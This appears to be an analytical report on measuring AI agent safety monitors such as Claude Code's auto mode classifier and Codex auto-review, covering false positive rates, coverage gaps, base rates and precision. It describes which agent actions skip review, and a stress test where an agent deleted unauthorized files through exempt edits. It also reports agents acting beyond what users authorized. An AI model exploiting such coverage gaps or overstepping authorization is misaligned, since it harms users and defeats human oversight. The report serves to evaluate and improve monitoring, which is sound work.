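The false positive rates near 10% are a poor guide to how often ordinary work would be flagged. All 166 harmless entries came from collections of attacks and resemble them, so they are unusually easy to misclassify, as the researchers point out. The test contains no everyday requests. Many of its entries are requests for hateful or pornographic text, which have little to do with detecting harmful agent actions such as deleting the wrong folder.

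NeuralTrust also tested AWS and Azure products, with very different results. In its jailbreak test, AWS caught 74.1% of attacks and Azure 33.0%, both with a false positive rate of 0.0%. Azure's recall was two and a half times as high in Li and colleagues' test. Much of the gap is probably because Li and colleagues counted Azure's filters for hate and violence as well as its attack detector, while NeuralTrust's jailbreak test used only the attack detector. A buyer who sees "Azure" in a comparison needs to know which Azure functions the tester ran.

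### Synthetic test sets

Of the four examples, only OpenAI's library has a page that clearly reports a test on agents' tool calls. The library's check compares each call and each result with the user's request. In one test case, the user asks for a meeting with a colleague, and the agent schedules it but also looks up the user's bank accounts. With the default model, GPT-4.1 mini, the check caught 98.6% of the dangerous traces at a false positive rate of 1%.

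Looking up bank accounts to schedule a meeting is an obvious overstep, and the test set may contain few of the ambiguous cases that were hardest for Anthropic's classifier. Half the test cases are dangerous, which also accounts for much of the library's near-perfect precision.

OpenAI reports recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. Other vendors should do the same, because a high AUC can hide poor recall at such rates. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model OpenAI tested, had an AUC of 0.943 but zero recall at a false positive rate of 1%. Its published precision implies a recall of about 80% at a false positive rate of roughly 1.5%. The model probably gave its top confidence score to many traces, including more than five of the 500 harmless ones, so no threshold could separate them.

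The sample configuration uses a confidence threshold of 0.7, but the documentation doesn't give the false positive rate at that threshold, so a developer can't assume it matches the 1% setting.

### Commissioned laboratory tests

Some vendors pay an outside laboratory to test their products. F5 (2026) announced that its AI Guardrails had blocked 98.36% of attacks (19,356 of 19,679) in a test by SecureIQLab. F5 hired the laboratory but says it had no part in designing or running the test. That removes one source of bias, but the announcement gives no false positive rate for this test.

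The same announcement describes a second SecureIQLab test, of AI Guardrails combined with F5's web application firewall. The product blocked 99.33% of prompt injections in the first test and 95% in the second, so its miss rate was about seven times as high in the second. The difference must come from the attacks or the setup, but F5 doesn't explain it.

SecureIQLab's *AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026) sets out a comparison that no vendor commissioned. It includes false positive testing, which makes it more useful in principle. But it excludes standalone firewalls for agents and for MCP (Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools), so it leaves out many products that specialize in checking tool calls.

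*Setting the standard*, from the vendor F5, concedes that the industry lacks broadly accepted, rigorous standards for testing whether these products work. Knowles (2026) reports in *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* that the testing firm NSS Labs has proposed a framework with support from F5, AWS and Microsoft. A buyer can use the framework's questions while remembering that three sellers helped with it.

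### Why comparisons need matched false positive rates

The invented monitor described earlier catches 80% of dangerous calls at a false positive rate of 5%, and 40% at a rate of 0.5%. If two vendors resold it under different names and each published the result for a different setting, one product would seem twice as good as the other. A fair comparison measures the share of dangerous calls each monitor catches at the same false positive rate.

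NeuralTrust claims to lead AWS by 18 percentage points and Azure by 59 on jailbreaks "at matched false-positive rates". But its own table lists a false-positive rate of 2.3% for NeuralTrust's model and 0.0% for both rivals. On the 10,800 harmless prompts, that is about 248 false alarms for NeuralTrust and at most five for either rival.

Nobody can work out the matched result from the published figures. At a threshold of 0.95, the strictest that NeuralTrust reports, the model's false positive rate is still 2.1%. Most of the harmless prompts that the model flags therefore have very high scores, and removing them would require an even higher threshold. NeuralTrust doesn't say how many attacks the model would catch at that threshold.

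NeuralTrust's test of toxic language shows how much the false-positive rate can matter in a comparison. At its strictest setting, NeuralTrust caught 88.6% of toxic texts and AWS caught 88.1%, which NeuralTrust calls essentially level. But NeuralTrust also flagged about 160 harmless texts to catch about 54 more toxic ones, while AWS flagged almost no harmless texts. At the same false-positive rate, AWS might well be ahead.

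Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, make a more serious attempt. They work for Constellation Network, the company behind the Gate AI detector, and they scored it on 12,111 text samples from 16 public datasets. For each dataset, they looked up the false positive rate that someone had published for a rival, moved Gate's threshold until it produced the same rate, and compared the results. On a dataset called Deepset, for instance, Lakera's published rate was 0.7%, or about three of 399 harmless prompts. With Gate set to match, its F1 score was 88.7% and Lakera's was 82.3%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

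The method is sound, but it works only where the necessary figures exist. Of the seven comparisons with Lakera, only two match Gate and Lakera at the same false positive rate. In one of those, the rate is 29.5%, which few buyers would tolerate in production. Two other comparisons use datasets that contain only harmless prompts, so there is no recall to compare. For the remaining three, nobody had published a false positive rate for Lakera, so Goehausen and Sousa set Gate's to 1% instead.

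Gate had other advantages. The researchers chose the matching threshold on the same samples they then scored, which they acknowledge slightly inflates the result. They had also trained Gate on other samples from the same datasets. Testing on whole held-out datasets would remove that advantage. For rivals other than Lakera, the report shows a matched comparison only where moving the threshold raised Gate's score.

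Goehausen and Sousa found that the false positive rate was the least often published of the measures they collected for competing products. Until vendors report this rate alongside recall, readers won't be able to check most claims that one product beats another.

### What independent testers found

In *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions* (2025), Palit and Woods of the University of Edinburgh identified 13 tools in the summer of 2024, nine of them proprietary. They could test only seven because most of the proprietary vendors didn't take part. Only four of the nine offered free trials. Vendors that expect to do badly have the most reason not to take part, so the tools that outsiders can test may be better than average.

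The researchers wrote or generated 500 prompts, 379 malicious and 121 harmless. They ran them once alone and once with the application's own instructions in front, as a real deployment might send them. They also used the public Deepset data. Lakera Guard was among the best tools in all three conditions, but its error rates moved a great deal:

| Condition | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
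| Prompts alone | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| Prompts with the application's instructions | 70.9% | 14.0% |
| Deepset | 70.7% | 0.7% |

The improvement on Deepset may come from simpler attacks or from vendors training on this widely used dataset. The choice of attack generator mattered just as much. With the application's instructions included, Lakera Guard missed none of the prompts from one automated tool, Garak, but 83% of those from another, PromptMap. Palit and Woods tested only text, and the products have changed since 2024, so their results are better evidence of how much test conditions matter than of how good these products are today.

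Mozilla.ai, which develops open-source AI tools, looked more closely at what agents do. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* describes a test on 13,054 function calls (also known as tool calls). The dataset labels each call as correct or faulty, with faults such as missing details or an irrelevant function. These faults are mistakes rather than attacks, and they are not necessarily dangerous.

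Neither of the two general-purpose judge models did well. GLIDER had a recall of 32%, and FlowJudge had a recall of 4%, which rose to 52% after the testers gave it three worked examples. FlowJudge was also inconsistent between runs, with agreement of about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one correct call, it gave the right score once in three attempts. The testers point out that neither model was designed to judge function calls. The results are a reason to avoid using a general judge as a tool call monitor, but they don't show how well a purpose-built product works.

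The same project tested open-source injection detectors on attacks hidden in emails and in tables. Sentinel caught 82% of the attacks in emails but only 2% of those in tables. The testers recommend PIGuard, which caught 96% of the attacks in emails and 94% of those in tables. Although they were independent, they also left out a figure that buyers need, PIGuard's false positive rate. The precision, recall and sample sizes they published imply that PIGuard flagged about a quarter of the harmless prompts.

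### Whether untuned results are representative

Lakera's documentation answers unfavourable tests in advance. It says accuracy measured on a small or untuned setup "is not representative", and that early results improve significantly with tuning. The false positive rates in circulation for Lakera's products do differ enormously:

| Harmless items | Who reports the rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
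| Lakera's internal benchmark, with calibration | Lakera, as cited by Goehausen and Sousa | 0.1–0.2% |
| Customers' traffic, with calibration | Lakera | Below 0.5% |
| Deepset | Palit and Woods | 0.7% |
| 121 prompts alone | Palit and Woods | 5.7% |
| 166 entries that resemble attacks | Li and colleagues | 12.7% |
| The same 121 prompts with the application's instructions | Palit and Woods | 14.0% |
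| WildGuard's harmless prompts | Earlier research, as cited by Goehausen and Sousa | 17.4% |
| ILION-Bench | The developer of a competing system, as cited by Goehausen and Sousa | 29.5% |

The tests used different versions and settings, so the table isn't a fair measurement of one product. But Lakera has a point, because several of these test sets consist of prompts chosen because they are easy to mistake for attacks, and most companies' traffic is easier to classify. False alarms also depend on the customer's business. Unit 42, the security vendor Palo Alto Networks' research team, found that guardrails commonly misjudged harmless requests to review code. That mistake would cause many false alarms at a software company but almost none at a hotel chain.

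Tuning can remove this kind of repeated error. NeuralTrust reports that it cut one classifier's false positive rate on short transactional messages from about 5% to zero without reducing recall. Sellers' comparisons are also open to the objection that rivals' products may have been tested without tuning, since neither NeuralTrust nor Li and colleagues describe calibrating those products first.

But tuning mainly corrects errors that someone notices. Lakera asks customers to review what the product flags and to report false positives. A missed attack produces no alert, so a customer's false positive rate could fall for months without the customer learning that the miss rate had risen. The "typical" customer may also be one whose calibration went well, if customers whose calibration went badly left or never switched on enforcement.

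A buyer can reasonably assume that outside tests overstate the false alarms it would see after tuning, but it has no similar reason to assume that they overstate the misses. Lakera's 0.5% figure would become a useful estimate if the company measured both rates on a customer's new traffic after tuning, and published the number of calls and how they were labelled.

### Licence terms that restrict testing

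A buyer who wants to run its own test should first check whether the licence allows it. Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* forbids customers to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking" of the company's materials, or to probe its software for vulnerabilities. Mindgard is an AI security vendor but doesn't make any of the monitors discussed here, and one licence can't show how common such terms are. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* found similar limits in the terms of service of leading generative AI companies, which prohibited independent safety research.

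A clause like Mindgard's could cover a customer's side-by-side trial of two products, even if the customer never meant to publish the results. A customer can get written permission to test the monitor and share the results with other buyers more easily before signing the contract than after.

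## Checking which actions the monitor sees

A monitor's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it reviews and fails to catch, so a 5% miss rate doesn't count the dangerous actions that it never reviews. Claude Code and Codex both let many actions run without review, because each check takes time and money and most actions are routine. A buyer therefore needs to know a monitor's coverage, the share of the agent's actions that reach it, before relying much on its miss rate.

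### Anthropic's three tiers

In auto mode, Claude Code sorts tool calls into three tiers. Tier 1 contains tools that can't change anything, such as tools for reading files or searching code, and anything the user's settings always allow. Tier 2 contains file writes and edits inside the project folder. Calls in these two tiers run without being checked by the classifier. The classifier reviews tier 3, which contains everything else: shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, and file operations elsewhere on the machine.

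Anthropic exempts project edits from the classifier because checking them would slow routine coding and because users can review them through version control. This is reasonable for source code, but less so for a file that controls a live system, where an edit may cause damage before anyone reviews it.

Coverage also depends on the user's own rules, so it can differ between two customers with the same product. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything unchecked. Narrower rules stay in force and apply before the classifier, so the classifier does not check the commands they approve.

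In its August announcement, Anthropic says that auto mode sends "each tool call" through a classifier, but its documentation lists calls that are exempt. The documentation is therefore the better source for buyers to rely on.

### OpenAI's sandbox boundary

By default, Codex can read files, edit files in a designated folder and run local commands inside its sandbox, all without network access. Auto-review doesn't check any of these actions.

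In the snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions from Trębacz and colleagues, the reviewer judged 720 requests, so its coverage was 7.2%. It approved 713 of those requests (99.0%), and 9,993 of all 10,000 actions went ahead (99.93%), but neither of these rates measures coverage.

OpenAI's published approval rates, 99.1% (from a separate sample) and 99.93%, are enough to estimate the share of actions the reviewer judged. The reviewer denied about 0.9% of the requests it judged, and those denials came to 0.07% of all actions, so it must have judged roughly 8% of all actions.

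Coverage of 7.2% is not necessarily bad, because the sandbox prevents some harm. If an agent tries to upload a password file while its network access is off, the upload fails. But the sandbox doesn't stop the agent from deleting the only copy of a file in a folder it is allowed to edit. A buyer's count of dangerous actions that skip review should include such deletions but not uploads that the sandbox blocks.

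Some actions may also leave the sandbox without review. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's internal users had a standing rule allowing every command that begins with "python". The snapshot has no category for actions that leave the sandbox under such a rule, so a buyer should ask whether the reviewer would check them.

### A stress test of auto mode

In April 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues) tested Claude Code's auto mode and counted the actions that skipped review as well as those the classifier judged. The test gave the agent 128 deliberately ambiguous requests covering four jobs: deleting old code branches, canceling stale jobs on a shared cluster, restarting unhealthy services and deleting old files from cloud storage. Both the agent and the classifier ran on Sonnet 4.6.

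Each task came in 32 versions, which varied in how explicit the request was, how many targets it could match and how much was at stake. The user named the exact job in the most explicit version of the cancellation request, and in the vaguest said only that the stale jobs "could use attention". For each version, the researchers fixed in advance which targets the user had authorized. They also included similar targets that the agent was supposed to leave alone, such as a colleague's job with nearly the same name.

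The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus, a larger model, labelled each one as dangerous or harmless by comparing the action's targets with the authorized list. A human checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 44.

| | All actions | Reviewed by the classifier | Never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, blocked | 27 | 27 | 0 |
| Dangerous, allowed | 115 | 64 | 51 |
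| Harmless, blocked | 22 | 22 | 0 |
| Harmless, allowed | 89 | 47 | 42 |
| Total | 253 | 160 | 93 |
| Miss rate | 81.0% | 70.3% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 19.8% | 31.9% | 0% |

The 93 unreviewed actions, 36.8% of the total, were all file edits in tier 2. Nearly all the dangerous ones came from the cloud storage job. The test environment kept its record of stored files in an ordinary file inside the project folder. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting stored files, it often edited the record instead, which had the same effect in the test. Ji and colleagues stress that the agent was using the most convenient tool it had, not trying to evade the classifier.

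The classifier had a 70.3% miss rate on the actions it reviewed, and gaps in coverage can't explain those misses. The agent deleted branches only with shell commands, all of which went to the classifier, but the classifier missed 17 of the 22 dangerous deletions. It also missed 15 of the 30 dangerous job cancellations that it reviewed. Anthropic lists both kinds of action among its examples of what auto mode is designed to block.

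The classifier was better at catching commands with many targets than commands that deleted a single wrong target. It may be reacting to how broad a command looks, because it can't check who owns the target without seeing the tool results. Across all actions, including the unreviewed ones, the miss rate was 94.4% when the request named a single target and 77.6% when it used the vaguest description of a group. Ji and colleagues caution that part of this difference comes from the mix of jobs at each level of specificity.

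Auto mode slightly raised the share of requests the agent completed safely, from 29.7% with all permission checks off to 32.8%. Most of the gain came from blocking unauthorized restarts of production services.

Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their results with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real overeager actions. They built their requests to test the limits of what a user had authorized, whereas Anthropic's cases came from ordinary work. They also used invented environments with simulated command-line tools and ran each request only once.

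The missing commands probably led the agent to edit files more often than it would in a properly configured workspace. In most companies, editing a local list would not delete anything from cloud storage. Some project files describe live servers or networks, but a change to one often takes effect only after another command, which the classifier could review. The exemption is most dangerous when another program acts on the edited file automatically.

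The 81.0% is therefore a poor estimate of the miss rate a typical customer would see. But the test shows how an agent can do damage through an exempt tool without an attacker or any intent to evade the monitor, which a test of the classifier alone would not have revealed.

### Combining coverage with the miss rate

The overall miss rate depends on two quantities:

overall miss rate = 1 − (share of dangerous actions reviewed × share of those blocked)

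In the stress test, 91 of the 142 dangerous actions (64.1%) reached the classifier, which blocked 27 of those 91 (29.7%). Its miss rate on the dangerous actions it reviewed was therefore 70.3%. The overall miss rate, which also counts the dangerous actions that never reached the classifier, was 1 − (0.641 × 0.297), or 81.0%.

The formula also shows the limit of improving the classifier. With the same coverage, even a perfect classifier would miss 35.9% of the dangerous actions, because it would never review them. A classifier that missed 17% of the dangerous actions it reviewed would miss 47% of all dangerous actions.

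The coverage in this formula is the share of *dangerous* actions reviewed. Vendors are more likely to know the share of all actions reviewed, which can be very different. Two of the jobs in the stress test illustrate this:

| | Job cancellation | Cloud storage cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All actions that skipped review | 42 of 89 (47%) | At least 49 of 88 (56%) |
| Dangerous actions that skipped review | 2 of 32 (6%) | 49 of 84 (58%) |

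The monitor reviewed a similar share of the agent's actions in both tasks. In the cancellation task, nearly all the unreviewed edits affected jobs that the agent was allowed to cancel, but in the storage task, nearly all of them affected files it was supposed to keep. Even a perfect classifier would have missed 6% of the dangerous actions in the cancellation task and 58% in the storage task, because those actions were never sent to it.

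The same reasoning applies to OpenAI's snapshot. If every dangerous action required leaving the sandbox, the reviewer would see all the dangerous actions even though it sees only 7.2% of actions overall. If half of the dangerous actions happened inside the sandbox, the reviewer would miss at least 50% of them, however accurate it was. The snapshot doesn't include the number of dangerous actions inside or outside the sandbox, so readers can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

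Very high coverage by volume can be misleading too. OpenAI said in March that its internal monitor left less than 0.1% of coding traffic uncovered. If that traffic amounted to 20 million sessions, 0.1% would be 20,000 sessions, about 20 times the number of moderate alerts the monitor had raised. The small share of uncovered traffic doesn't show whether those sessions were harmless. Rein and Kaufman, who were outside reviewers, found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood in July 2026. OpenAI says it has added monitoring of whole trajectories for a long-running model used inside the company.

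A vendor can estimate its coverage of dangerous actions by running known dangerous scenarios through the complete product and recording whether each harmful action reached the monitor. The scenarios need to let the agent choose its own tools, because testing the monitor on a ready-made shell command assumes that the agent would have used the shell.

A buyer may also want to weight the actions by how much damage they could do. Missing one deletion of a customer database can matter more than missing a hundred deletions of temporary files.

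### Changes and tests since April

Anthropic has changed the classifier since the stress test, but the main exemption remains. According to Anthropic's documentation as of November 2026, edits in the working folder skip the classifier, except for writes to protected paths. Customers can add rules that block particular actions or force a prompt, which is worth doing for any project file that controls a live system.

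Several of the changes target the kinds of mistakes that Ji and colleagues observed. The classifier now has default rules against affecting other users' jobs on a shared cluster and against deleting resources that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. When the agent commits or pushes code, the classifier also checks whether the change would leak secrets or expose more than intended, so it can catch some dangerous edits that skipped the initial review. These changes may have lowered the 70.3% miss rate on reviewed actions, but they would do less to stop an unreviewed edit that takes effect immediately.

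When a feature called Code Mode is on, the agent writes a program that makes tool calls. The classifier reviews the program once before it runs, but doesn't review the individual calls. A buyer comparing coverage figures should ask whether such a program counts as one reviewed action or as many unreviewed ones.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the work on vague requests to 69 kinds of task and two coding agents, Codex and OpenCode. Depending on the agent and model, 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted affected the wrong target or went further than necessary. This suggests that vague requests cause mistakes well beyond the four jobs in the April test. But the researchers switched off approval for each action, so the results don't show how many of these mistakes a monitor would have caught.

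Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode again in *Shall We Approve?*, on a problem that would remain even if the monitor reviewed every action. A monitor can review a command without being able to see what the command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever cleanup instructions a project contains, so the same command might delete temporary build files in one project and the source code and its entire history in another.

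The researchers built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a tool that secretly deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode on, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm. The researchers then replaced auto mode's classifier with their own system, Caper, and kept the same agent and the same model making the decisions. Caper runs each command in an isolated container, reports the effects to the model for approval and undoes the command if the model rejects it. With Caper, 6.9% of the tasks ended in harm.

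Those results are good evidence that seeing a command's effects helps, but weaker evidence about auto mode as Anthropic ships it, because Wu and colleagues ran the classifier on an OpenAI model and the agent on the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash. They also designed Caper and the test themselves. On SABER, a benchmark from other researchers that covers a wider range of harms, the improvement was smaller, from 14.8% to 10.0%.

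In the coverage formula, a harmful `make clean` that the classifier approves counts as a miss on a reviewed action, while a harmful file edit that skips the classifier reduces coverage. Caper addresses only the first problem, because it reviews shell commands and leaves file edits to the surrounding product. Auto-review may not check either kind of action. Wu and colleagues note that most of the harms in their tests would happen inside Codex's default sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check actions.

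## Converting error rates into false alarms per thousand tool calls

A buyer usually wants to know how often a monitor will interrupt an agent's work and how many of its alarms will be real. To work these out from a false positive rate, the buyer also needs to know the share of calls that the monitor reviews and the share of those calls that are dangerous. Vendors rarely supply either figure.

### From a percentage to a count

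Auto mode's classifier had a false positive rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's tests, so it wrongly blocks about four of every thousand harmless calls it reviews. Calls that skip review can't set off an alarm, so the count for a thousand calls of all kinds depends on coverage:

false alarms per thousand tool calls = 1,000 × share of all calls that are harmless and reviewed × false positive rate

If the classifier reviewed half of an agent's calls and nearly all of them were harmless, it would raise about two false alarms per thousand calls.

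That calculation assumes the classifier reviewed all 10,000 calls in the test, which Anthropic doesn't confirm. If some calls skipped review, the figure is four false alarms per thousand calls, including the exempt ones, and the false positive rate on reviewed calls is above 0.4%.

| Share of calls reviewed | False alarms per thousand calls of all kinds, if the test held only reviewed calls | The same, if the test included exempt calls | False positive rate on reviewed calls, if the test included exempt calls |
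|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 4 | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 0.8% |
| 25% | 1 | 4 | 1.6% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 4 | 4% |

Anthropic doesn't publish the share of calls its classifier reviews, so a reader can't tell which row or column applies. A customer can find out from its own logs by counting all calls, reviewed calls and blocked calls separately.

In the Codex snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, auto-review's seven denials come to 0.7 per thousand actions overall, or 9.7 per thousand actions reviewed. Some of the denials may have been correct, so there were at most 0.7 false alarms per thousand actions overall. Auto-review may therefore interrupt an agent less often than Anthropic's classifier does, even though it denied a larger share of the actions it reviewed.

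Conversely, a very high false positive rate can produce few false alarms if it applies to a rare kind of call. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested guards that check whether data has changed between an agent reading it and acting on it. When the change was harmless, a guard that compared version numbers blocked 80% of the actions. That guard would raise eight false alarms per thousand calls if such changes affected one call in 100, but only 0.08 per thousand if they affected one in 10,000. Another guard checked the facts that made the action safe, such as whether a file still passed validation, and blocked none of the harmless cases. It let through no unsafe action of the kinds its rules described, but it missed all five hazards that the rules left out.

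### Precision at realistic base rates

Precision, the share of alarms that concern dangerous calls, follows from the same kind of counting. Let *b* be the base rate among reviewed calls, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. Out of *N* reviewed calls, *Nb* are dangerous, and the monitor catches *Nbr* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and the monitor flags *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of those. Dividing the correct alarms by all alarms gives

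precision = *br* ÷ (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

This is Bayes' rule applied to the probability that a flagged call is dangerous. The next table uses auto mode's 0.4% false positive rate and 17% miss rate. Anthropic measured them on different test sets, so combining them requires assuming that both would hold on the same traffic.

| Base rate | Dangerous calls caught, per 100,000 reviewed | False alarms, per 100,000 reviewed | Precision |
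|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 41,500 | 200 | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |

The top row resembles the vendor test sets in which half the cases are dangerous. The monitor is equally accurate in every row, but a security team that expected the top row's precision could find that 49 of every 50 alarms were false.

The argument comes from the older field of intrusion detection. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small computer installation that logs a million records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. The base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a false positive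 rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real.

Axelsson concluded that false alarms limit the usefulness of an intrusion detector more than missed intrusions do. The same holds for auto mode's classifier if one reviewed call in 1,000 is dangerous. Eliminating every miss would reduce damage but raise the classifier's precision only from 17% to 20%, whereas cutting its false positive rate by 90% would raise precision to about 68%.

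Axelsson also calculated the chance that an item is harmless when the detector raises no alarm. This chance is close to 100% whether the detector is good or bad, because nearly all items are harmless. If one call in 1,000 is dangerous, 99.98% of the calls that auto mode's classifier allows would be harmless. A vendor could truthfully advertise that figure, but 99.9% of calls would be harmless without any monitor.

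Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, measured the effect on detectors that read the records of finished agent sessions. One of their detectors had an AUC of 0.879. With 2% of sessions hijacked, its precision was 7.6%, or 12.2 false alerts for every true one. Meta's AlignmentCheck, a published monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's goal, had an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. When Abbasi et al. ran it on an open model with its standard decision rule, its precision at the same base rate was only 9.6%.

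Precision also depends on the kind of harmless work being monitored. With the base rate fixed at 2%, Abbasi and colleagues moved the first detector's precision between 3.9% and 11.7% by changing only how many of the harmless sessions were hard to classify. They also audited eleven published evaluations of similar detectors. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test sets that mixed dangerous and harmless cases, and none of the evaluations varied that share.

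### What is known about real base rates

There is little published evidence on how often agents attempt dangerous actions. Several figures that look like base rates measure something broader, narrower or different.

The largest sample is in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyzed 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API. About 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Most irreversible actions aren't dangerous, since the category includes sending an ordinary email to a customer. Some dangerous actions, such as switching off a security setting, can be reversed. Claude labelled each call without seeing the rest of the session, and some calls may have been simulations.

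The precision estimate depends almost entirely on what fraction of those irreversible calls are dangerous, which nobody has measured. Assuming the monitor reviewed all tool calls, auto mode's error rates would give a precision of about 63% if every irreversible call were dangerous, and below 2% if only one in 100 were.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers 20,574 real coding sessions, with 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In about 10% of the episodes, or roughly eight per 100 sessions, the agent had gone beyond the request. Only 11 episodes fell into the most severe class of damage, or about one per 1,900 sessions. A buyer who counts all overreach as dangerous would get a base rate about 150 times as high as one who counts only the most severe damage.

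Both counts have gaps. Tang and colleagues could find only problems that developers complained about in the chat, so they missed damage that nobody noticed or that a developer repaired without comment. The language model that rated severity agreed with human experts on only 64% of a test sample. The study also counts only actual damage, while a monitor's base rate should include dangerous attempts that failed or that someone refused.

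The numbers are much higher with a looser definition. *Wink* (2026) reports coding-agent misbehaviour in about 29% of real user sessions, using classifiers tuned so that at least 80% of their flags were correct. That is useful for improving an agent, but this definition of misbehaviour covers much more than the dangerous actions a monitor should block.

Other figures come from already filtered traffic. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Ordinary sessions should have much lower rates. OpenAI's internal monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 sessions, but that figure excludes any cases the monitor missed.

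None of these sources gives the base rate used in the precision formula, which is the fraction of calls reaching the monitor that are dangerous. That fraction may be well above the fraction for all calls, because exempting file reads removes many harmless calls and few dangerous ones. For now, a buyer would do better to calculate precision for a range of base rates, perhaps from one in 100 to one in 10,000, than to rely on a single estimate.

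### From calls to sessions

People experience false alarms by the session. At a false positive rate of 0.4%, and with independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in *n* harmless reviewed calls, 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, rises quickly:

| Harmless calls reviewed in the session | Expected false alarms | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 26 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 33% |
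| 500 | 2 | 87% |

The chance of at least one false alarm depends on whether the monitor's errors are independent, but the expected number of false alarms doesn't. The errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent deploying software issues many similar commands, and a classifier that wrongly flags one will probably flag the next. A blocked agent may also try a variant of the same action and set off a second alarm.

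False alarms therefore tend to bunch together in certain sessions. Suppose 100 sessions each contain 100 harmless reviewed calls. The monitor should raise about 40 false alarms in all. If the errors are independent, about 33 sessions will have at least one. If the false alarms come in bursts of four, only about ten sessions will be affected, but they will be much more annoying.

Some kinds of work trigger far more false alarms than others. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) ran a rule-based monitor over recorded AgentDojo sessions. The rules required prior approval for actions such as payments and deletions, but the recordings contained no approvals. The monitor fired on 29.3% of harmless sessions overall, but on 79.2% in banking and 11.1% in travel, since ordinary banking tasks involve moving money. An average across a vendor's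 customers could likewise mislead a company whose agents mostly do one kind of work.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that a team at one customer, the technology company Gusto, found an auto mode denial in roughly 10% of the company's session transcripts since mid-May 2026. This matches the 10% in the table for sessions with 26 reviewed calls, but it would also fit longer sessions with clustered errors, or a lower false positive rate. Vorwerck doesn't report how long the sessions were.

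The Gusto figure also counts all denials, including correct ones, so at most 10% of the transcripts contained a false alarm, and the true share could be far lower. Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the classifier does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. Supporting that claim would require knowing how many of the denials were correct, but the article's only evidence is favourable accounts from individual users.

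### What a false alarm costs

How much a false alarm disrupts work depends on what happens next. In auto mode, the agent usually has to retry only once, which may take just seconds and need no one's attention.

Retrying after a false alarm is easy only if the agent has another acceptable way to do the job. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a test of agents under manipulation in conversation, compared two guards that check calls before they change anything. Tool-Guard intervened in 2.6% of harmless episodes, and 91.7% of the episodes it blocked, harmless or not, still ended safely. PG-CHECKLIST blocked at least one call in 24.7% of harmless episodes, and only 64.6% of its blocked episodes recovered. In 101 harmless episodes, it never approved the authorized action, and 100 of those episodes failed.

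A guard that rarely interrupts harmless tasks can still be disruptive. In another comparison in *TACT-Bench*, one guard interrupted 4.8% of harmless episodes and another interrupted 15.5%, but all ten harmless episodes that the first guard interrupted went on to fail. A count of false alarms doesn't include these outcomes, so a buyer also needs to know how many of the interrupted tasks were eventually completed.

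Repeated false alarms are more disruptive, because they can trigger auto mode's limits of three denials in a row or 20 in total. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, three in a row would almost never happen if errors were independent. But if each retry after a false alarm had a 30% chance of being wrongly blocked again, 9% of initial false alarms would lead to three in a row. The limit of 20 matters less for most users, because a harmless session would usually have to be very long to reach it.

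When a session reaches either limit, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, which takes time and can also reduce safety. In an Anthropic-commissioned experiment with 1,053 paid testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's block rate stayed flat. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Even so, a run of false alarms could leave decisions to a user who has largely stopped reading the prompts.

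If no user is present, auto mode ends the process instead. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. and found that it had worked until 5 a.m. If that job had been running with no way to ask for help, three false alarms in a row at 11 p.m. would have ended it six hours early.

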